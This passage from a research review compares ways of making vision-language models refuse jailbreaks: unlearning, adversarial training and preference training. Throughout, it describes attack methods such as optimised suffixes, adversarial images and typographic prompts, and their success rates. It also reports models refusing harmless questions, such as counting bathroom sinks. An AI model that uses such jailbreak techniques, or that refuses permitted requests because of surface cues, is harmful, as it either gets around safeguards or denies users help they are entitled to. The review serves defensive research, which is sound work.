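ℓ_u = average over unsafe x of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x))).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.6. At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the loss is about 2.31. If training cuts π_θ(x) to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls to about 0.75, and at a hundredth, to about 0.20. So the loss pushes the model away from its old behaviour, but the push weakens as the model moves away. In this version, x contains only the harmful question and its image.

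Both methods could easily damage the rest of the model. When Chen and colleagues used the standard unlearning losses alone, training was often unstable and some models collapsed. They therefore added the ordinary next-token loss on harmless examples. For RMU, a further term keeps the internal vectors for those examples close to their original values:

average over harmless x of ‖M_θ(x) − M_ref(x)‖².

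The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B look much better than those of mixed tuning:

| Method | Harmful VLGuard questions: attack success, original → three reworded tries | Harmless VLGuard questions: refusals, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tuning | 0.23% → 54.98% | 4.48% → 91.76% |
| NPO | 2.49% → 12.92% | 2.51% → 11.69% |
| RMU | 1.29% → 10.18% | 1.25% → 7.56% |

The RMU model refused 18.11% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, compared with 14.72% for the untuned model and 68.68% for mixed tuning. RMU lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on each of four benchmarks of ordinary visual questions.

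The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 60.27% in attack success and more than 84.20% in unnecessary refusals. These figures match percentage-point differences in the results table, not relative reductions. On the 13B model, the three-try attack success rate was 69.23% with post-hoc tuning and 8.96% with RMU, a difference of 60.27 points. The unnecessary refusal rates in the table above were 91.76% and 7.56%, a difference of 84.20 points.

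#### What the unlearned model actually says

Chen and colleagues also sorted the unlearned models' replies to VLGuard's original harmful questions, as they had done for the untuned and mixed models:

| Model | Harmful | Irrelevant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| Mixed tuning | 0.23% | 0.00% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

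The RMU model hardly ever refuses. Nearly all its replies are irrelevant text, as we might expect from a method that scrambles the model's internal vectors. Chen and colleagues present this as a different way of being safe, and irrelevant text doesn't help an attacker. But it also doesn't explain to users why they aren't getting an answer or direct them to help, as a refusal can, and they might mistake it for a genuine answer.

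It also makes the over-refusal results harder to interpret. They count only refusals of harmless questions, so they would miss cases where the RMU model responded with irrelevant text. The paper breaks down the replies to harmful questions but not to harmless VLGuard questions. The accuracy scores suggest that ordinary questions are mostly unaffected, but those questions look much less like the unlearned data than the harmless VLGuard questions do. The 7.56% may therefore understate how often RMU fails on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

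Unlearning can create shortcuts, so the claim that it avoids them because it uses no safety labels is also too strong. The method has no reference refusals, but the developer sorts the examples into a set to unlearn and a set to keep, and the loss treats them differently. If "share" appears only in the first set, the model can learn to scramble its vectors whenever that word appears. The results suggest that this happened slightly, since rewording harmless questions to begin with "share" increased the RMU model's refusal rate from 1.25% to 7.56% but did not change the untuned model's. Joining harmful answers to the questions may have kept the effect small by giving the model much more harmful content to associate with the scrambling.

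Unlearning with more safety data protects better against the attack, but it also makes the model refuse more reworded harmless questions. With only a tenth of the safety data, the attack succeeded against RMU within three tries 22.12% of the time, but refusals of these harmless questions fell to 1.97%.

Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5, at 7B and 13B. Neither the rewording nor their suffix attack searched for the unlearned model's own weaknesses, so 10.18% and 12.92% are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

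### Would better tuning data be enough?

If the opening words cause the problem, the obvious fix is to rewrite the instructions so that each opening word is equally common among refused and answered questions. P(w | refused) and P(w | answered) in the formula above would then be equal, so the opening word would not help predict whether a question is refused. This would take little work, since VLGuard has only about 3,000 training pairs. Chen and colleagues did not include it among their comparisons, and no other study seems to have tried it on VLGuard. Their results therefore show that unlearning beats supervised tuning on unbalanced data, but not whether it would do so on balanced data.

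The best evidence that rebalancing might work comes from text-only experiments by Xue and colleagues. They used their refusal triggers to create 248 harmless training examples, each with a helpful answer, and compared them with about 22,000 general-purpose examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety tuning | Tuned with 22,000 general examples | Tuned with 248 matched examples |
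|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: OR-Bench (harmless but toxic-looking) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Refusals: Koala (ordinary requests) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refusals: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Attack success: SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Attack success: HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

The small matched set reduced over-refusal much more than the general one. The model had refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so it was plainly reacting to something other than harm, and the matched examples almost eliminated those refusals. But with them, the model gave slightly more harmful answers, and it still refused more than half of the OR-Bench questions. Qwen2.5 showed a similar trade-off. The tests used ordinary harmful prompts, so they don't show whether matched data would stop an attack that removes the usual cues.

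Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, they tuned it to refuse harmful requests for a location in an image, which it would otherwise answer with a point or a box. They also created harmless versions of ambiguous questions based on social stereotypes by adding neutral facts that identified the right person.

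Training on the full mixture raised the refusal rate for harmful location requests about stereotypes from 15.0% to 92.8%, and for their harmless counterparts only from 0.3% to 1.3%. When the harmless safety examples were left out of training, the model refused all the harmless requests.

Those examples also had to match the form of the request. When the researchers removed all safety data that asked for a written answer, including the harmless examples, the model refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless questions, compared with 24.7% when trained on the full mixture. Even carefully matched examples can introduce a new shortcut. Here, a model could learn to answer whenever a question comes with extra explanation, without checking whether the explanation makes the question safe to answer.

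The reference answers may need more variety too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in safety responses can make text-only models more sensitive to superficial cues, even if the openings contain no explicit refusal. VLGuard's refusals typically begin with the same apology, and rewriting only the questions would not change that.

Guard models, which classify responses as harmful or safe, have a similar problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that refusal phrases in two of their training sets appeared almost exclusively in responses labelled safe. A classifier can learn from this to label a response safe because it contains a refusal phrase, regardless of the rest of the text. Another guard model, Aegis2, had a wider range of safe responses added to its training data, including ones that redirect the user without a standard refusal.

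### Do newer models use similar shortcuts?

No published study appears to have repeated the opening-word test on a vision-language model newer than LLaVA-1.5, but the over-refusal has reappeared. *SafeGRPO* (2025) includes a comparison in which VLGuard tuning was applied to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model. According to Shayegani and colleagues, who quote the result, refusals of MOSSBench's harmless questions rose from 21% to 95%. Using a more capable model evidently didn't prevent this side effect. We can't tell from this result whether the cause was opening words, alarming images or a general shift towards refusal.

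*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested three safety datasets, including VLGuard and SPA-VL, on newer open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The tuned models refused more often in safe everyday situations and gave fewer useful warnings in unsafe ones. This too looks more like a general shift toward refusal than an improved ability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

Some commercial models also respond to a cue unrelated to the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same text prompts with and without a blank image. The prompts came from OR-Bench and looked toxic but were harmless.

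| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, blank image attached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

Each test used 100 prompts. On neutral requests, the blank image raised refusals by at most two percentage points for three of the four models, so it mattered mainly when the topic was already sensitive. On the toxic-looking prompts, the increase was about 30 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, while three other open models showed no such effect.

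The colour and size of the blank image also changed the refusal rate, which is hard to justify on grounds of risk, even if a developer might reasonably make a model more careful when a user attaches an image. In the three models whose refusal rate rose, telling the model to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues didn't examine the models' training data, so they can't say whether the cue came from an imbalance like VLGuard's. The blank image reduced attack success on harmful OR-Bench prompts by 5 to 18 points, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 23 to 51 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

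## Does adversarial training carry over to attacks it was not trained on?

The tuning sets discussed so far are fixed, so an attacker can look for prompts they leave out. Adversarial training makes that search part of the training. It looks for inputs on which the current model fails, trains the model on them, then searches again on the updated model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the standard objective for images as

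minimise over θ: the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, of Loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the change δ that most damages the model's answer to image x. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that the model still gives the right answer y. The search produces only the kinds of attack it was built to produce, so any robustness to other kinds must come from transfer.

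### How SafeMLLM works

Yin and colleagues developed SafeMLLM, a version of adversarial training for harmful requests, after finding that VLGuard tuning stopped few white-box attacks. SafeMLLM leaves the image encoder frozen and tunes the projector and the language model with LoRA. It trains on only 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary questions about images. Training runs for 250 rounds, each with four questions of each kind, and takes about four hours on one A100 GPU.

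Every round has two steps. In the first, the weights stay fixed while the method searches for a perturbation. It places a block of vectors before the harmful question and another after it, each as long as eight tokens. It then adjusts both blocks with forty small steps of gradient descent, making the model more likely to begin by agreeing and less likely to begin by refusing. The front block stands in for an adversarial image, because these models receive the image before the text, and the rear block stands in for an adversarial suffix.

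In the second step, the blocks stay fixed and the weights change. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a refusal r and an agreeing opening c for each harmful question x. If B₁ and B₂ are the two blocks, the defence loss is

L_def = − Σ log p(r | B₁, x, B₂) − λ · Σ log σ( log p(r | B₁, x, B₂) − log p(c | B₁, x, B₂) ),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The first term is the ordinary next-token loss for the refusal. The second is a contrastive loss, which compares the refusal with the agreeing opening. Before the multiplication by λ, it adds about 0.69 for a question on which the two are equally probable, 0.05 if the refusal is 20 times as probable, and 3.04 if the agreement is.

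The contrastive term is not enough on its own. It depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a model can satisfy it while making both answers very unlikely. When Yin and colleagues trained without the first term, the models often produced meaningless word fragments.

The same update includes a utility loss on the ordinary examples,

L_utility = − Σ log p(y | I, q),

where y is the reference answer to question q about image I. The training minimises the sum of L_def and L_utility. The blocks start from scratch in every round, so the model can't simply memorise one perturbation.

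### Why one kind of perturbation might cover several attacks

The language model receives every attack as a sequence of vectors. A suffix can only use the vectors of real tokens, and an image can only use those that the encoder and projector can produce. SafeMLLM's search has neither restriction, so at any position it has more freedom than a real attacker. If the model still refuses under these perturbations, it might also refuse under the more restricted ones.

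But the argument has gaps. Real attackers can alter many more positions than the eight in each block, since an image occupies 576 positions in LLaVA-1.5-13B and the suffixes in the tests had 32 tokens. The argument also doesn't cover typographic prompts, because the harmful question in SafeMLLM's training is always text.

To test the front block as a stand-in for images, Yin and colleagues replaced it with a real image, altered pixel by pixel, during training. They then ran the ImgJP image attack on the tuned models. The attack succeeded 5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B after training with real images and 6% after training with blocks. On the 13B model, both rates were zero. Each training round took four to seven times as long with real images, so using blocks saved a lot of computation with little loss of protection.

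They also removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the ImgJP attack on the three 13B models:

| Version of the method | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Without the front block | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Without the rear block | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the ordinary refusal and agreement losses | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Without the contrastive losses | 23% | 18% | 0% |
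| Complete | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row tests transfer, because training without the front block includes nothing that stands in for an image. This training still stopped most of the image attacks. Removing the front block made the most difference for InstructBLIP, where almost a quarter of the attacks then succeeded. The attack success rate for LLaVA was close to zero in every version, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the earlier safety training of its language model, Vicuna-1.5. They don't report the reverse experiment, in which a model trained with only the front block is tested against a suffix attack.

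### Six attacks on six models

The main test used the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023. None of the six attacks appeared in training. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | Untuned | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (optimised image) | 64.00% | 1.50% |
| VAA (image optimised for toxic text) | 35.83% | 0.42% |
| GCG (meaningless suffix) | 59.00% | 0.00% |
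| AutoDAN (readable added text) | 81.17% | 0.17% |
| FigStep (typographic prompts) | 35.00% | 0.00% |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful words below a picture) | 16.46% | 0.10% |

The highest attack success rate for any single model was 6%, for ImgJP on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same attack succeeded 88% of the time on the VLGuard-tuned version of that model.

Some of these attacks are closer to SafeMLLM's training than others. ImgJP and GCG, like SafeMLLM's own search, look for inputs that make the model begin by agreeing, so they mainly test whether the defence extends from unconstrained vectors to real images and strings. VAA has a different goal and FigStep uses no optimisation, so the near-zero rates on those two are better evidence of broad transfer.

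The white-box attacks were adaptive, because Yin and colleagues ran them on the tuned weights. But they used standard attacks with standard settings and didn't design one around SafeMLLM's training. GCG succeeded on none of the 600 prompts, but this result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only six searches, one per model. A longer search, or several from different starting points, might have found a suffix that works.

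It is harder to assess whether the harmful questions used in training and testing overlap. The 100 training questions came from GPT-3.5, while the AdvBench prompts used for three of the attacks came from an uncensored version of Vicuna, so copies are unlikely. But both sets cover common kinds of harm. Yin and colleagues say they kept the ordinary test questions separate from the training questions, but they don't mention doing this for the harmful ones. Although the results show that the protection transfers to new attack methods, it remains unclear how far it extends to new topics.

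#### The cost on harmless questions

Without the utility loss, the tuned models often refused harmless questions. One refused to say how many sinks were in a bathroom. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of each model's answers to 100 ordinary questions out of 10. Removing the utility loss lowered the average score from 6.81 to 2.10 for MiniGPT-4-13B and from 7.34 to 1.97 for InstructBLIP-13B, but only from 7.45 to 7.29 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Two of the three models therefore learned hardly anything about when not to refuse from the search for failures, and needed the ordinary examples for that.

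The complete method did little harm to ordinary performance. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions about images, the six models' total scores changed by between −0.7 and +3.5 points. Scores for reading text in images were less stable. InstructBLIP-7B's fell from 22.6 to 13.5 and MiniGPT-4-13B's from 14.2 to 9.3, so these two models may resist typographic prompts partly because they read less well. That explanation doesn't apply to LLaVA, whose reading scores rose slightly.

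Neither test of answer quality includes harmless requests that look alarming, where over-refusal usually appears. The tests also leave out requests without an image. In the training data, every ordinary example has an image and none of the harmful questions does, so a model could lower its loss by refusing any request without an image. It would then do very well against GCG and AutoDAN, which Yin and colleagues ran without images. This shortcut can't explain the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench results, because those prompts have images. Harmless text-only questions would show whether it contributes to the GCG and AutoDAN results.

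### Does text-only adversarial training protect against images?

Yin and colleagues compared SafeMLLM with R2D2 and CAT, two adversarial training methods from 2024 for text-only models. They applied each method to the language model alone, then reconnected that model to the encoder and projector. R2D2 searches over actual text, while CAT perturbs the continuous vectors that represent it. Neither method uses images in training, so the results on image attacks measure transfer from text to images. The table gives averages for the two LLaVA-1.5 models.

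| Attack | Untuned | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (text) | 63.00% | 39.00% | 3.00% |
| AutoDAN (text) | 82.50% | 36.00% | 29.00% |
| ImgJP (optimised image) | 67.00% | 44.00% | 6.50% |
| VAA (optimised image) | 48.75% | 17.50% | 2.50% |
| FigStep (typographic) | 43.00% | 41.00% | 17.00% |
| MM-SafetyBench (typographic) | 25.31% | 21.30% | 8.32% |

CAT's relative reduction was 95% on GCG suffixes and 90% on ImgJP images, so on LLaVA nearly all of its protection carried over from text to optimised images. This fits the idea that the language model handles text and images as the same kind of vector. R2D2 protected less against both attacks, but its reductions were also similar, at 38% and 34%.

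Typographic prompts were harder for both methods to defend against. R2D2 lowered the FigStep rate by only two points, or one prompt in a test of 50. CAT's relative reduction was 60%, well below its result on optimised images. A FigStep image presents a readable request through the encoder rather than pushing the model's vectors in an unusual direction, and it may not trigger a refusal learned from typed text. Zong and colleagues found a similar result with ordinary safety fine-tuning, where a text-only dataset left the FigStep rate at 87%.

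CAT's partial success shows that text-only training can help with typographic prompts. Models becoming worse at reading text in images is unlikely to explain the improvement, because LLaVA's reading scores after CAT fell by about four points in the 7B model and rose by about two in the 13B model. The benefit varied widely between models, however. CAT cut FigStep's success rate from 34% to 2% on InstructBLIP-7B, but the rate rose from 22% to 28% on MiniGPT-4-7B.

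The comparison doesn't prove that continuous perturbations made CAT better than R2D2, since the methods may differ in other ways. A fair test would change only the type of perturbation and keep the questions, losses and amount of training the same.

### Training on real images and suffixes

In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained on altered images and computed suffixes instead of blocks of free vectors. They first released their method as ProEAT and later renamed it E2AT.

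One part of the method trains the projector F_p to give similar outputs for an image x and its altered version x′:

L_projector = ‖F_p(x′) − F_p(x)‖².

The other part tunes the projector and language model together. Lu and colleagues combined 520 harmful AdvBench questions with altered photographs, in which no colour value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They added a GCG suffix to each question and trained the model to refuse. Ordinary examples supplied a second loss, and the method adjusts the weight of each loss as training proceeds:

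weight of the adversarial loss = A / (A + N),

where A and N are running averages of the adversarial and ordinary losses. If A is 1.4 and N is 0.6, the adversarial loss gets 70% of the weight. The training therefore concentrates on whichever task the model is currently doing worse.

The main test used JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of ready-made attacks. It includes logical and persuasive rewordings, jailbreak templates, and two kinds of typographic prompt. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

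| Attack | Untuned | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 64% | 5% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Template | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| FigStep | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| Query-relevant images | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 45.2% | 11.2% | 5.4% |

ProEAT's advantage over VLGuard comes almost entirely from the templates. ProEAT did worse on FigStep, where it removed only half of the successful attacks. It also lowered the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 0.2% for Bunny-v1.0-4B, a small open model from 2024, and from 43.4% to 6.8% for mPLUG-Owl2, from 2023.

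The LLaVA figures for typographic prompts are not reliable. A second table in the paper reports the same combination of image and suffix training, with the same accuracy on ordinary questions, but gives 7% for FigStep and 27% for query-relevant images. Depending on the table, ProEAT either stopped all the query-relevant attacks or had little effect on them. The discrepancy is hard to see in the averages, which are 5.4% in one table and about 7% in the other.

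#### What each kind of training contributed

Lu and colleagues also trained the projector alone, on pairs of clean and altered images. This lowered LLaVA's FigStep rate from 36% to 4% and its rate on query-relevant images from 32% to 16%. The training involves no harmful requests or refusals, so learning to refuse can't explain the fall. The rates may have fallen because the projector passed on less visual detail. Both terms in L_projector come from the projector being trained, so it can reduce the loss by making all its outputs more alike. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 55% to 53%, but such a benchmark may not show whether the model can still read a sentence in an image.

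In another experiment, they trained Bunny for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with either image perturbations or suffixes, but not both. Training with image perturbations cut the average attack success rate from 27% to 7%, and the rate for text templates from 46% to 7%. Training with suffixes left the average at 27%, but the rates for some attacks changed greatly in opposite directions. The rate for FigStep, which uses typographic prompts, fell from 42% to 14%, the same level as with image perturbations, while the rate for logical prompts rose from 23% to 40% and the rate for persuasive ones from 7% to 23%. Some protection therefore carried over in both directions, from altered images to text templates and from suffixes to typographic prompts. Suffix training hardly changed the rates for templates and query-relevant images, perhaps because the search for each suffix took only ten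 steps. Each result comes from a single short training run, so the differences may not be general.

Perturbations in embedding space are not always better training material than suffixes. When Lu and colleagues replaced the suffixes with such perturbations, FigStep's success rate against LLaVA was 41%, slightly above the 36% for the untuned model. SafeMLLM also perturbs embeddings, but its rate was zero, so the type of perturbation alone doesn't determine how well a model handles typographic prompts.

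#### The cost, and the adaptive tests

After adversarial training, accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about images, rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA but fell from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2. The Bunny figure probably understates the loss. Bunny's accuracy was 54.7% after the first epoch, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. The nearly perfect robustness in the main results matches the second and third epochs, after which accuracy was 52.7% and 51.3%. The Bunny model with 0.2% attack success therefore seems to have lost about three or four points of accuracy, rather than less than one.

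The wording of the refusals also affected how much ordinary accuracy LLaVA lost. With one fixed refusal for every harmful question, its FigStep rate was zero, but its ordinary accuracy was only 50.5% because it gave the same refusal to legitimate questions. Part of its protection therefore came from refusing too much. With varied refusals from GPT-4, its ordinary accuracy was 57.7% and its FigStep rate was 18%.

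Lu and colleagues describe three further attacks as adaptive and assume an attacker who fully understands the defence. BAP, which optimises the image and text together, succeeded on 68 of 100 attempts before training and 2 afterwards. GCG fell from 98 to 8, and AutoDAN from 100 to 8. ProEAT had trained the model on GCG suffixes, so the GCG test used a stronger version of an attack it had already seen. BAP and AutoDAN are less like the training attacks. Lu and colleagues don't explain how the attacker used knowledge of the defence in any of the three attacks, or which harmful requests the tests used. If the requests came from AdvBench, as they did in Yin and colleagues' GCG and AutoDAN tests, the model had probably been trained on the same questions.

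### Keeping answers correct when the image is altered

SafeMLLM and ProEAT train the model to refuse. Wang, Xie and colleagues wanted the model to keep answering ordinary questions correctly when an attacker had altered the image, so their work addresses false answers more than harmful requests. They tested only image attacks.

To build their defence, they first trained a new CLIP encoder from scratch on billions of images, altering each one during training to make it harder to match with its caption. They then built a LLaVA model on this encoder and applied adversarial visual instruction tuning, which uses the ordinary instruction-tuning loss but first runs a short search to alter each image so that the reference answer becomes less likely. They left the instruction and answer unchanged and kept training the encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

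The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. With a limit of 4/255, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255.

| Model | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE, an earlier robust encoder | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New encoder, ordinary tuning | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
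| New encoder, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| New encoder, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness came from the encoder. The models in the last three rows share an encoder, so the differences between them show the effect of instruction tuning. Tuning at 4/255 added 5.3 points under attacks of that size but only 2.8 under attacks twice as large, so the added protection extended to larger changes than the model had been tuned on but weakened quickly. Tuning at 8/255 added 11.3 points against the larger attacks and lowered the score on unaltered images by 5.3 points.

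The ordinary LLaVA in this table has a smaller encoder that works at a lower resolution, which makes the defence's loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The model tuned at 8/255 scored about seven points lower than a LLaVA whose encoder has the same resolution, both on VQAv2 (69.4% against 76.6%) and on TextVQA, which requires reading (38.9% against 46.1%).

In a further test, the attacker tried to make the model output one of six exact messages, using up to 5,000 search steps and changes of up to 16/255. Adversarial tuning had used at most five steps and 8/255. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts on ordinary LLaVA, 65% with FARE, 20% after tuning at 4/255, and 3.3% (two of 60) after tuning at 8/255.

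However, blocking the attacker's message is easier than answering correctly. For two of the six messages, the attack never succeeded on the model tuned at 8/255, but the quality of the model's image descriptions fell by more than half compared with attacks at 4/255. The altered images also began to show parts of the attacker's message as visible writing, apparently because writing worked better on this model than noise. Adversarial training against noise may therefore leave typographic prompts as an easier way to attack the model, and Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest training on those as well.

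Adversarial instruction tuning did not work without a robust encoder. A LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder collapsed completely when trained this way. The paper gives no further details, so other settings might have worked, but the result fits the fact that a language model can't easily recover information the encoder has lost.

### Can adversarial training overfit?

FARE is a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. On Stanford Cars, which tests identifying car models, it classified only 12.7% of images correctly under attack, compared with 88.0% for the new encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that FARE had overfitted to ImageNet. The new encoder was also larger and had learned from different data, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. Even web-scale adversarial training didn't make the new encoder robust on every dataset.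 On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it classified 5.0% correctly under attack, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tracked this kind of overfitting during training. They studied CLIP as an image classifier, which chooses the best label for an image rather than writing answers. In adversarial prompt tuning, the model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a few vectors that replace a hand-written phrase such as "a photo of a". On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the loss on attacked images stayed low throughout training for classes the model had seen. For unseen classes, it rose as training went on, and the gap between it and the loss on clean images kept widening.

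The table shows averages over 11 datasets with attacks limited to 4/255. APT is an existing adversarial prompt tuning method, and ADAPT is the remedy Chen, Zhuang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Seen classes, attacked | Unseen classes, attacked | Unseen classes, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (robust CLIP, no prompt tuning) | 14.62% | 16.14% | 42.16% |
| APT | 27.40% | 10.96% | 30.13% |
| ADAPT | 27.48% | 15.65% | 38.98% |

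APT nearly doubled accuracy under attack on the seen classes but was about a third less accurate than TeCoA on the unseen ones. On EuroSAT, an extreme case, APT's accuracy was 54.81% on seen classes and 5.33% on unseen ones, a drop that testing only the seen classes would have missed.

According to Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, the tuned vectors take a shortcut by learning to undo the particular patterns that the attack produces on the seen classes, and these patterns don't carry over. ADAPT trains extra "decoy" vectors to pick up such patterns and pushes the main vectors away from them. It also keeps the main vectors' output close to that of the original hand-written phrase.

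The averages suggest that forgetting matters too, because clean accuracy on unseen classes fell almost as steeply as accuracy under attack. Of the unseen-class images that each model classified correctly when clean, TeCoA still classified about 38% correctly under attack and APT about 36%. Much of the apparent loss of robustness is therefore a general loss of accuracy on new classes. ADAPT's ablations point to both causes. Without the term that separates the main vectors from the decoys, accuracy on attacked images of unseen classes was 13.16%, so about half of the gain over APT came from that separation. Most of the rest presumably came from staying close to the original phrase. Even with both, ADAPT only returned accuracy on unseen classes to roughly its level before prompt tuning.

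These classifiers are much simpler than a model that has to recognise and refuse a harmful request, so the same pattern may not appear in SafeMLLM or ProEAT. Over Bunny's three epochs of ProEAT training, the success rates of held-out attacks fell or stayed level, which is the opposite trend. But Bunny's ordinary accuracy also fell, and the harm topics were not held out. A closer comparison would leave one topic out of the harmful training questions and, after each epoch, measure how often attacks on that topic succeed and how often the model refuses harmless questions about it.

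## Do preference training, reasoning and reinforcement learning generalise better than trained refusals?

Adversarial training changes the prompts used to train a model to refuse. Other researchers have kept ordinary prompts and changed what the model learns to do with them.

VLGuard's reference answers to harmful requests are mostly short apologies, so similar that the model mainly has to learn when to apologise. Preference training uses two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring model rates them. Training on reasoning labels keeps the ordinary next-token loss but replaces the apology with an answer that describes the picture, explains the danger and then responds safely.

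An opening word can predict a stock apology but not the description of a particular picture. The word could still determine whether the model writes a warning or a normal answer, so none of these signals rules out shortcuts.

### Preference pairs in SPA-VL

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built mainly for training, though Chen and colleagues used it as an unfamiliar test for VLGuard-tuned models. Its training set has 93,258 samples covering 53 kinds of harm. Each sample contains an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The images come from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and Google's Gemini models wrote three prompts for each: an easy question, a harder question and a statement. Twelve sources supplied the answers, including a Gemini model that the researchers jailbroke to obtain bad ones.

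GPT-4V then picked the better answer in each pair, putting harmlessness before helpfulness. An automatic classifier still labelled 11.7% of the chosen answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones, so some pairs only teach the model to prefer a less harmful answer to a more harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, on these pairs in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs themselves. If y⁺ is the chosen answer to prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

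L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where π_θ is the probability under the current model, π_ref the probability before training, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at about 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, it falls to about 0.49.

The other method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. It first trains a reward model r to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. The vision-language model then writes its own answers y, and training maximises the average of

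r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The second term discourages the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

The table shows attack success rates on two benchmarks from which SPA-VL took no data.

| Test | Untuned | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench: typed request only | 34.52% | 0.00% | 0.60% |
| MM-SafetyBench: generated picture | 7.74% | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| MM-SafetyBench: writing in an image | 22.62% | 0.60% | 0.00% |
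| MM-SafetyBench: picture and writing | 17.26% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| AdvBench: plain harmful requests | 98.08% | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| AdvBench with an added instruction to agree | 99.81% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

The third row is especially good evidence of transfer to a new channel. Zhang and colleagues removed every image with more than five words from SPA-VL, so the model had little chance to learn from text in images. VLGuard's success on typographic prompts is harder to interpret because the dataset includes memes and advertisements.

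The AdvBench rates before training are doubtful. Zong and colleagues measured only 6.45% for plain AdvBench requests on the same untuned model, even though they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which should have given the higher of the two figures. The teams probably prompted the model differently, so the low rates after training are more informative than the size of the fall. Those low rates also come only from fixed prompts, since no test in the table used an attack optimised against the trained model.

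#### What happened to harmless questions

Zhang and colleagues assessed helpfulness by comparing answers and didn't report how often the trained models refused harmless questions. When both answers were safe, GPT-4V rated the PPO model's answer above its own 71% of the time and the DPO model's 51% of the time. In one of their examples, however, a DPO model declined to say what to do about a dog that seemed to have eaten somebody's pretzels.

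That question began with "what", as do many harmful questions in SPA-VL. One example proves little, but it fits a test by Chen and colleagues in which rewording harmless questions to begin with "what" doubled the refusal rate of a PPO model trained on SPA-VL. So PPO didn't prevent the model from learning a word shortcut. We can't say whether PPO weakened the shortcut, because the VLGuard models were trained on different data and responded to different words.

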